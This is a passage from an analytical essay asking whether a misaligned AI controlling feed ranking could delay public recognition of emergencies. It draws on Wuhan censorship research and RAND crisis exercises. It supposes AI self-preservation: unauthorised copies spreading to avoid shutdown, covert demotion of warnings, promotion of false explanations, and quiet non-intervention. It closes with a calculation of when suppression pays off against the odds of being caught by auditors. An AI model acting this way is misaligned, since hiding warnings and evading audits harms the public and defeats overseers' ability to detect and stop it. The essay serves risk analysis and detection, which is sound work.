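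This is a serious objection to the argument about ranking. What people see in their feeds hardly matters if the engineers can end the emergency by themselves, and a ranking system has no posts to hide if the engineers don't know about the emergency.

But specialists can notice a problem and still fail to act on it. They may disagree about how serious it is, or work for a company that would lose money by stopping. Outsiders can then pressure them, as Hanna-Attisha did with her press conference in Flint. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents and create protected channels for whistleblowers. Both would get information to people with the power to act, without relying on a feed. The EU already requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, or two days for the most severe. Nolan notes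 that no US law requires OpenAI to disclose incidents like the one on the wiki.

Premise 5 therefore seems false for a sudden emergency that people across a country can see or feel. It is often true for a hidden one, but the 2026 cases suggest that this is usually because too few people have the information or understand it. Suppression by ranking could make the most difference after residents, victims or outside researchers start posting warnings and before a newspaper or government takes them up. That period lasted months in Flint but hardly existed for the attack on Hugging Face, because the victim was a well-known company that could publish the news itself.

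## Past attempts to hold back news of an emergency

Nobody has caught an AI hiding news of an emergency, but governments have tried to. The closest parallel is the first three weeks of COVID-19 in China, when doctors had begun to post warnings but officials had not told the public that the disease spread between people. This period is a rough test of premises 4, 5 and 6 together, because the suppression could do harm only if people did not notice it, did not get the news elsewhere and lost something by learning late.

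### Wuhan, December 2019 to January 2020

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 December | Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, and seven others warn contacts on the chat app WeChat |
| 31 December | Wuhan's health commission issues its first public notice; the streaming app YY blocks 45 related keywords |
| 3 January | Police summon Li and tell him to sign a letter accusing him of "making false comments" |
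| 20 January | Officials confirm that the virus passes between people |
| 23 January | The government locks down Wuhan |

Most of these dates come from *Censored Contagion* (2020), a study by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. YY stores its list of forbidden words inside the app, so the group could decode every new version. The group had checked for updates hourly since 2015. The words YY added on 31 December included "unknown Wuhan pneumonia", "SARS variation" and the name of the city's health committee. The app did not send messages that contained any of them.

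WeChat filters messages on its owner's servers, so outsiders cannot read the list of blocked words. Citizen Lab set up a group chat between three of its own accounts, one registered in China, and sent news articles through it. When an article failed to reach the Chinese account, the researchers cut it down until they found the words responsible. Between 1 January and 15 February, they found 516 blocked combinations of words about the coronavirus outbreak. Some criticised the government, but others were neutral, such as "US Centers for Disease Control" with "coronavirus".

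That total is weak evidence of censorship during the crucial three weeks. Citizen Lab found 384 of the combinations in February, after officials had confirmed that the virus spread between people, and may have found some of the other 132 in late January. The YY list is much better evidence of early censorship, but YY is a streaming app, and most people in Wuhan would not have relied on it for medical news.

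People found ways round the filters. Some wrote "virus of officialdom", which sounds like "coronavirus" in Chinese, until WeChat blocked that as well. In March, after censors removed a magazine interview with Ai Fen, another Wuhan doctor who had raised the alarm, people reposted it in emoji and Morse code. Others used virtual private networks (VPNs) to reach foreign websites that the government blocks. *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) found that the crisis led people to look for news of the outbreak and then exposed them to unrelated material that could damage the government. But VPN downloads jumped only in late January, when the lockdowns began, according to The Economist's *Covid-19 inspired people to circumvent censorship in China*. Officials had confirmed the main fact by then, so the rise in VPN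 use came too late to shorten the delay.

The doctors' warning had reached some specialists much sooner. Taiwan's disease-control agency says one of its officials saw it on an internet forum in the early hours of 31 December. Taiwan began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan that day.

### How much of the delay was censorship

Officials confirmed human transmission 21 days after the doctors' warnings. Nobody seems to have measured how much of that delay came from censorship, officials' silence or real uncertainty, but some of it can be roughly attributed to specific causes.

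At first there was real uncertainty about the disease. Li mistakenly told his contacts that patients had SARS, a similar disease, and the health commission said in its first notice that investigators had found no clear evidence of spread between people. Chinese authorities published the virus's genetic sequence on 12 January, according to *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 transmission*.

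The six days from 14 to 20 January are much harder to excuse. The Associated Press later reported, from internal documents, that on 14 January the head of China's National Health Commission privately told provincial officials that transmission between people was possible and that the situation was grave. The public wasn't told until 20 January. Officials may have known enough to warn people even earlier, since a foreign ministry spokeswoman later said China had been notifying the United States about the epidemic since 3 January.

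Censorship mattered mainly because it kept other people from breaking the officials' silence. The police statement about the eight "lawbreakers" probably did more to keep people quiet than any keyword filter, because every doctor in Wuhan could read it and see that speaking out risked punishment. Without censorship, the city might have become alarmed some days earlier. But officials controlled the test results and the power to order closures, so freer discussion would not have removed the whole delay. The officials' silence therefore seems to be the largest cause of the delay, at least from 14 January.

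### Fear, friction and flooding

In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Roberts (2017) divides Chinese censorship into three methods. Fear means threatening or punishing people so that they censor themselves. Friction means making information slower, more expensive or less convenient to get. The Great Firewall, for example, blocks foreign websites, though anyone with a VPN can still reach them. Flooding means publishing so much distracting material that people miss other information. Roberts and her co-authors estimate that government workers write about 448 million of these distracting posts a year under false names, mostly around crises.

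Friction is the method most like demotion. In an interview, The Monkey Cage's *China is weaponizing online distraction* (2018), Roberts includes "rearranging search results" among its forms. She also includes the removal of individual posts, since people can usually find the same information somewhere else. In each case a determined reader can still get the news, but most readers are impatient and take what is easy to reach. (Flooding corresponds to burying.)

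Friction also tends to escape notice. In a survey of Chinese cities that Roberts cites, only half of internet users knew that the Great Firewall existed. People who ran into a block could mistake it for a computer fault. Other surveys found that about 3 to 5 per cent of urban residents used a VPN. Those who knew about VPNs but did not use one mostly said that they had no reason to, did not know how or could not be bothered, and very few said they were afraid. This supports premise 4, since people can live with heavy censorship for years without realising it. Demotion should be even harder to notice, because the reader never sees an error page.

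### Which posts censors remove

A government that wants to stay in power may not need to hide everything embarrassing. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts built a system that downloaded millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before censors could remove them, then checked which disappeared. They report in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013) that censors removed posts that could help people act together, whatever those posts said about the government, and were no more likely to remove harsh criticism of the state than other posts.

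After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, a rumour spread in China that iodised salt protected people from radiation, and shoppers rushed to buy it. Censors removed many posts about the rumour, even though it had nothing to do with the Chinese government. When police arrested the artist Ai Weiwei that April, posts about him surged and so did censorship. King attributes that censorship to the risk of protest, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media*.

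Other researchers disagree about the motive. *Dilemma of Criticism* quotes a rival view, that the Communist Party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. Citizen Lab's results fit that view somewhat better, since 192 of the 516 blocked combinations concerned China's top leaders and only seven concerned petitions or mobilisation. But Citizen Lab tested articles from news sites, mostly state media, which rarely call on people to organise.

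If King, Pan and Roberts are right even in part, a suppressor could leave most complaints alone and hide the posts about where to meet or how many have joined. That would take far fewer demotions than hiding the whole subject, and anyone searching for it would still find plenty. People might all know about the danger and still stay at home, like Chwe's four neighbours.

### Whether people look for what is missing

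Premise 5 would be weak if people readily went to another source. Chen and Yang (2018) tested this in *The Impact of Media Censorship* with about 1,800 university students in Beijing. They gave a fast VPN, free for 18 months, to a random group of the students who didn't already use one. Nearly half of that group never used it, and almost none of the rest spent time on blocked foreign news sites.

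Chen and Yang also encouraged some of the students to read foreign news. For two months these students received newsletters about blocked news sites, and for another two months they could win $2.50 in each of four quizzes by finding answers on the Chinese edition of *The New York Times*. Their time on that site rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week, according to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary by the Stanford research centre SCCEI. They kept reading after the quizzes stopped, learned more about censored events and came to trust the government less. About 23 per cent of the newly exposed students later paid to keep their access.

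The students had underestimated what they were missing, rather than being indifferent or afraid, and a small push was enough to change that. People therefore can't be relied on to look for news of a crisis that their feed leaves out, but they may look for it if someone tells them where.

Word of mouth did little to make up for the lack of interest. When a student read foreign news and knew about a sensitive event, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. If she had five roommates and told nobody else, she would inform about 0.6 people on average, too few to keep the news spreading. Chen and Yang could measure only roommates, so the true figure may be higher. The students were also not in an emergency, and Roberts cites survey evidence that many more people used VPNs in the days after a chemical warehouse exploded in Tianjin in 2015.

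### Sudden blocks and slow ones

On 29 September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram. Using posts tagged with a location in mainland China, Roberts and William Hobbs found that the number of people posting to Instagram each day fell by almost half, so the block partly worked. But everyone who stayed needed a VPN, and one VPN app, VPN Express, rose overnight from the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China to the sixth. Hobbs and Roberts estimate very roughly that 8 to 16 million people evaded the block.

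Most new Twitter users from China seem to have wanted entertainment, since they mainly followed singers, actors and athletes. But by their second day they were mentioning Hong Kong politics about as often as established users. Views of Wikipedia pages that China had blocked also jumped, including pages about the 1989 Tiananmen massacre. The government had blocked something people used every day, which led them to learn how to reach other material it was hiding.

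After a dispute with Google in 2010, the Chinese government slowed the company's services for years and did not block them outright until 2014. Hobbs and Roberts suggest that this may have led people to give up Google gradually, without a sudden reason to get a VPN. That is plausible, but Google had a strong Chinese rival in Baidu, whereas Instagram had no close substitute, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of gradual blocking.

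Quiet, gradual suppression probably lasts longer than abrupt suppression, mainly because people are less likely to notice that anything is missing. Most Canadians were unaware even of Meta's abrupt block on news, and demoting a story about an unfamiliar danger doesn't interrupt any habit people already have.

But gradual suppression is harder to sustain during an emergency, because people post and search more as the emergency grows. Roberts calls crises and sudden, visible censorship the "Achilles heel of friction" in Stanford APARC's *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*.

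### What a delay costs

Premise 6 depends on how fast the harm grows. If something doubles every T days, a delay of d days allows d ÷ T more doublings, so it grows by a factor of

2^(d/T)

With T = 3.5 and a delay of 14 days, there are four doublings and the harm is 16 times as large.

| Time to double | 7 days' delay | 14 days' delay | 21 days' delay |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3.5 days | 4 times | 16 times | 64 times |
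| 5 days | 2.6 times | 7 times | 18 times |
| 7 days | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times |
| 30 days | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 1.6 times |

Lai, Ruktanonchai and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions for containing the COVID-19 outbreak in China*, modelled what would have happened if China had introduced its travel limits, isolation of patients and social distancing earlier or later. In the preprint, acting one, two or three weeks earlier would have cut cases by 66, 86 or 95 per cent, while equivalent delays would have multiplied them by 3, 7 or 18. The reductions are close to those in the five-day row of the table, which are 62, 86 and 95 per cent.

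Another model also shows a large effect from delay, but its estimate is higher. *China's Fight Against COVID-19* cites an estimate that five more days of delay would have tripled the epidemic. That implies a doubling time of about 3.2 days. If growth had continued at that rate, three weeks' delay would have multiplied cases by about 100 instead of 18.

Censorship cannot be blamed for the full 95 per cent. Lai and colleagues estimated the effect of earlier measures rather than earlier news, and starting three weeks earlier would have meant locking down Wuhan on 2 January, when the evidence could not have justified it. The six days after 14 January are a fairer test. If cases were doubling every five days, government action six days sooner would have reduced them by about 56 per cent (1 − 2^(−6/5)).

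Some of the benefit would not have needed a government order. On 18 January a Wuhan neighbourhood held a New Year banquet for more than 40,000 families, many of whom would presumably have stayed away if they had known the virus was spreading between people. But Johns Hopkins' *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China* reports that the most effective measure in the model was finding and isolating patients quickly, which residents could not have organised by themselves.

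The same formula can estimate how much a harm would grow during the delays that demotion might cause. In the earlier example, hiding 30 per cent of exposures delayed a strong story by only 12 hours and a weaker one by about three weeks. A harm that doubles every five days grows by about 7 per cent in 12 hours, and to 18 times its original size in three weeks. Premise 6 is therefore most likely to hold when a harm grows fast but the story about it spreads slowly. This combination is unusual, because a fast-growing harm tends to give people more to talk about. Early COVID-19 had both features for a few weeks, since infected people took days to fall ill and many appeared to have flu.

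In some emergencies, harm builds at a steady rate rather than doubling repeatedly. If a town's pipes release the same amount of lead each day, waiting twice as long roughly doubles the exposure. This still harms the children who drink the water, but the suppressor has much less to gain from a short delay.

### Where the comparison fails

The Chinese state had powers that an AI controlling only a feed would lack. It could summon Li to a police station, tell newspapers what to print and keep laboratory results to itself. One police announcement that Citizen Lab found lists 254 cases of people penalised for "spreading rumours" between 22 and 28 January. If the AI demoted a doctor's post, the doctor could still ring a reporter, and the reporter could still publish.

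With all those powers, the state kept the public from learning one crucial fact for about three weeks, and it may not have been sure of the fact itself for part of that time. Ranking alone would probably be less effective at hiding a danger that fills hospitals, which counts against premise 5.

In Wuhan, the people hiding the news were among those who would have to respond to the emergency, so it could not surprise them as it did the public. A misaligned AI would have to hide the news from officials too. That could make the delay worse, because nobody in authority would be preparing in secret. But it would also give the AI a powerful opponent, because an official who learned the truth would have every reason to announce it.

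An AI might be able to hide its censorship better than YY did, because a trained ranking model needs no keyword list. YY's list was a file that outsiders could read, with a date on every change. Citizen Lab kept an excellent record of it, but that record did not help anyone in Wuhan at the time. The group published its findings in March 2020, about two months after the keywords appeared and six weeks after the government had confirmed what the keywords were used to hide.

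## The argument applied to three imagined AI emergencies

In 2025 RAND asked officials, former officials and policy analysts to advise the US president in an imaginary crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise. A cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. A week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own were responsible and are still spreading.

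The players wanted very different responses depending on who had attacked. If it was China, they wanted to deter it from going further, perhaps by mobilising forces near Taiwan. If it was an AI, they wanted to work closely with China to lock down networks. They thought it would be very hard to deter China and cooperate with it at the same time. So even after people recognise harm, they still have to learn that AI caused it and then agree on a response, and a ranking system might delay any of these three steps.

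The three cases below are thought experiments, and their events, dates and numbers are imaginary. All three assume that premise 1 is true and that a misaligned AI controls ranking on several large platforms.

### Payments and power fail across a region

AI agents that process payments for several banks and balance a region's electricity supply stop following instructions. On the first morning, shops can't take cards and a million homes lose power.

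| Day | Evidence | Who has it | How it spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dark homes and rejected cards | Everyone in the region | Direct experience, radio, phone alerts |
| 7 | Records of what the agents did | The banks, the electricity company, the AI's developer | Official briefings, leaks to reporters |
| 30 | Technical findings, a count of the losses | Investigators, insurers | Hearings, newspapers |

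Ranking could not hide this harm, and some feeds might not be working at all. TikTok's power cut in January 2026 stopped millions of Americans from posting videos or opening their feeds, according to Bloomberg Law's *TikTok US Blames Power Outage for Glitches After Landmark Deal* (2026).

The AI would have more influence over what people believed about the cause. People would start guessing on the first day, and the ranking system could favour posts that blamed a foreign attack. Those posts would hardly affect the engineers, who would have the agents' records. Smith and colleagues' players also identified steps worth taking whatever the cause, such as isolating suspect data centres. But if most voters were sure by day 7 that China was responsible, the government might find it harder to ask China for help. This is speculative, and the belief would have to spread quickly, because the investigators'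 findings would probably be public by day 30.

### Copies that nobody authorised

Copies of an AI model start running on rented servers without its developer's knowledge. They earn money online and use it to rent more servers. Nobody is hurt in the first month.

| Day | Evidence | Who has it | How it spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One odd network connection | A hosting company, in a log nobody has read | It doesn't |
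| 7 | Similar oddities at three companies | One engineer at each | Support requests, a question on a forum |
| 30 | A pattern across the companies | A researcher who has compared them | A mailing list, a long post, a call to the developer |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list unexpected network connections and unusual requests for permissions among the signs that an AI is acquiring resources without authorisation. They rate isolated incidents as Level 2 and a consistent pattern across different deployments as Level 3. Somebody has to compare the incidents to see that the level has risen. If a feed or search engine hid the engineer's question on day 7, the other two engineers might each keep thinking their fault was local.

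The AI would have to hide only a few posts with small audiences, and an outside audit would struggle to detect this. But engineers also use private mailing lists and can phone one another. Even without suppression, they might fail to recognise the problem, since Somani and colleagues find no consensus on the best warning signs of a loss of control. For months, nobody recognised the AI agents' messages on the German wiki, although they were public.

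Whether a delay matters depends on when the copies become too widespread to shut down. Suppose they start in five data centres, the number doubles every 30 days, and investigators can shut them all down only while there are fewer than 50. The copies reach that limit on about day 100:

30 × log₂(50 ÷ 5) ≈ 100

If investigators need 20 days after the first public warning, the warning has to come by day 80. A week's delay changes the outcome only if the warning would otherwise have come between days 73 and 80, because an earlier warning would still be in time and a later one would be too late anyway. If the warning is equally likely to come on any of the first 100 days, a week's delay has a 7 per cent chance of changing the outcome, and three weeks' delay has a 21 per cent chance. A short delay would therefore usually do no lasting harm but would occasionally be disastrous.

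People might also recognise an emergency in time and still fail to prevent it. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario about the next few years of AI, safety researchers at an invented company called OpenBrain write a memo warning that its model Agent-4 is working against them. An insider leaks the memo to *The New York Times*, and 20 per cent of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. In one of the two endings, a committee of company and government representatives still votes 6–4 to keep using the model, because the evidence is inconclusive and a Chinese rival is two months behind. The failure comes after the public has learned of the danger, when the people in charge disagree about what to do. A fictional scenario shows only that this sequence is conceivable. But Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that two crisis exercises run by their institute showed that policymakers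 did not fully understand what a loss of control would mean.

### An outbreak with a hidden cause

A laboratory that uses AI to design experiments accidentally releases a new virus. Doctors see that people are ill, but nobody outside the laboratory knows that AI was involved.

| Day | Evidence | Who has it | How it spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few patients with an unfamiliar illness | Two hospitals | Messages between doctors |
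| 7 | A cluster of cases, the first test results | Health officials, patients' families | Official notices, local news, social media |
| 30 | Full hospitals | Everyone | Every news outlet |
| 30 | Records linking the virus to the AI | The laboratory, the AI's developer | An insider or an official inquiry |

Ranking could hide the illness most effectively in the first week or so, when doctors and families are posting about it and officials are still unsure, but by day 30 it could no longer do so. Even a week's delay in responding could more than double the size of the outbreak.

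If hospitals reported unusual cases directly to health officials, the feed would matter less. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) summarises another series of RAND exercises, ten sessions with 119 people about the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. The participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which direct reporting would help provide.

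AI's role in the outbreak could stay hidden much longer than the illness. Doctors would isolate and treat patients the same way whatever the cause, so the delay might make little difference to them. It would matter a great deal if the laboratory was still using the AI and could release something else. Shenk and colleagues' participants debated whether it is better to restrict AI models or to concentrate on the people who might misuse them, but nobody would have that debate about an outbreak that looked natural.

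Suppose a technician at the laboratory correctly posts on day 7 that an AI designed the virus. People would already be blaming foreign governments and drug companies, much as the Soviet Union claimed that AIDS was an American bioweapon, a case Schroeder and colleagues mention in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*. Without documents, the technician's post would look like another such rumour. A responsible platform might demote it under its misinformation rules, and the AI would then not have to suppress it.

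### How the premises fare

Premise 1 is assumed throughout, so the table compares the other five.

| Premise | Payments and power | Unauthorised copies | Outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Ranking changes what people notice | Only the cause | Probably, except for people already investigating | Probably, until people nearby fall ill |
| 3. Partial suppression slows the news | No, for the harm | Probably, while few people are posting | Probably, in the first week or so |
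| 4. Nobody notices the suppression | Unlikely, with so many people looking for news | Likely | Likely at first |
| 5. Other routes are too slow | No | Often | Briefly for the illness, longer for the AI link |
| 6. Delay changes the outcome | Perhaps, through blaming the wrong culprit | Only near the point of no return | Yes for the illness, perhaps for the AI link |

The argument that ranking matters is weakest for the payments failure. It is stronger for the copies, because news of them would be easier to keep suppressed, and for the outbreak, because even a short delay would be harmful.

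### One platform or several

Suppose someone uses three platforms, and each has an independent 40 per cent chance of showing her a story this week. She has a 78 per cent chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.6³). If an AI hides the story completely on one platform, her chance falls to 64 per cent. If it only halves the chance on each of the three, her chance falls to 49 per cent. Moderate demotion on every platform can therefore reduce her chance of seeing the story more than total suppression on one, and it would be harder for her to notice.

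An AI that controlled only one platform might do better to promote a false explanation than to demote the true one, since people could still read the truth elsewhere. Once a false explanation became popular on that platform, it could spread to others without the AI's help. People would write the false posts, so the AI would not have to invent anything. Promotion leaves more evidence than demotion, though, such as a post's huge view count.

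Promoting false explanations would suit the payments failure, since everyone would already be looking for someone to blame. It would be a mistake for the copies, because a false explanation would make people realize there was something to explain. In the outbreak, an AI might demote early reports of illness, then promote false explanations once the illness was common knowledge.

AI-run accounts could also make it harder to agree on a response. In Future Timeline's *AI swarms could hijack democracy without anyone noticing* (2026), Daniel Thilo Schroeder warns of "synthetic consensus", the illusion that everyone agrees. If most visible comments opposed closing the laboratory, people who wanted it closed might think they were alone and stay quiet. The AI could run such accounts without controlling ranking, although ranking could make them more prominent.

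### A dull report and an ordinary ranker

Now suppose no AI wants to hide anything. On day 30 the researcher who has found the unauthorised copies posts a careful report called "Irregular account activity at three hosting providers". Using X's published weights again, let each viewer have a 1 per cent chance of liking it, 0.5 per cent of replying, 1 per cent of reposting it, 0.2 per cent of copying the link and 0.1 per cent of clicking "Not interested". Its score is

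0.005 + 0.025 + 0.01 + 0.04 − 0.0432 ≈ 0.037

This is about a fifth of the dog joke's score, so few people would see the report. A misaligned AI that secretly halved the score would achieve almost nothing, because the report would already rank near the bottom. People could also lose interest in reports like this over time. RAND (2026) expects that damaging AI incidents may become "a persistent feature of the environment", and people rarely share news of things that happen every week.

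The researcher would have trouble telling whether someone had buried her report on purpose. In an American survey that Ibrahim and Girmay cite, the most common ways users diagnosed suppression of their own posts were noticing a drop in engagement (44 per cent) and looking from a second account (42 per cent). Neither check would help her, since both could give the same result for a boring post and a demoted one. Ibrahim and Girmay write that only a platform's own records could separate what the algorithm did from how the audience behaved.

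An accident can also look deliberate. During TikTok's outage, California state senator Scott Wiener said the app had stopped him from sharing a post about immigration enforcement for several hours, according to PBS News Hour (2026). A general outage would have affected some political posts too, but the subject of the post made censorship seem plausible.

Comparing similar reports would give better evidence than looking at one. An auditor could collect pairs of equally dull reports by people with similar followings, where one person blames an AI system and the other blames a human operator. If the reports about AI consistently reached fewer people, she would have a reason to investigate. The gap would not prove intent, because readers might find AI faults less interesting and the ranker might have learned this. Engineers inside the company could test further by changing only the culprit in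 a report and scoring it again, or by scoring the original with a ranking model from before the AI had access.

Even these tests could miss a deliberate choice not to intervene. An AI that maintained the ranking system might see the report falling in the rankings, understand why it mattered and do nothing. The engineers would find no altered weight or hidden multiplier, so they would need evidence of what the AI knew, such as working notes, which it might not have written.

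People miss the warning whether it was buried by accident or by a misaligned AI, but the two cases need different repairs. If it was an accident, engineers could reward the ranker for showing reports from trusted specialists. A misaligned AI might find a way around that change, so engineers would have to take away its access.

### Why an AI would use ranking at all

An AI capable of controlling several platforms would probably have more direct ways to protect itself. In one of the RAND exercises, players pointed out that an AI spreading as widely as the one in their scenario would probably have compromised much of the telephone and internet network. Such an AI would gain little from rearranging feeds. In the *AI 2027* ending where the committee votes to continue, the next model, Agent-5, controls the evidence that reaches the committee. The committee's ten members can stop Agent-5, so it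 makes more sense to influence them than millions of people without that power.

Some people become suspicious of Agent-5, but few listen to them because earlier fears about AI did not come true. Once the company releases the model to everyone, even suspicious people often change their minds after long conversations with it. Nobody needs to censor feeds in this story. But the story assumes an AI far more persuasive than any person, so it is a poor guide to what a weaker AI would do.

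Ranking could still be useful to an AI before it has such abilities. If it already maintains the ranking code as part of its job, it needs no new access, and each extra week may let it gain more access. Suppression would also be hard to attribute, because staff who noticed certain posts losing reach would have several innocent explanations, whereas cutting off a telephone network would alarm everyone.

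This makes ranking cheap to use but not free, because discovery could bring about the shutdown that the AI wanted to avoid. In the example of the copies, the AI escapes without suppressing anything if the first warning comes after day 80, which happens 20 per cent of the time. A week's delay raises this to 27 per cent. If q is the chance that staff catch the suppression and shut the AI down, its chance of escape becomes

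0.27 × (1 − q)

That is less than 20 per cent once q is above about 26 per cent, so an AI that weighed the risks this way would leave the feed alone if it expected auditors to catch a week's suppression more than about one time in four. For a three-week delay, q would have to be above about 51 per cent.
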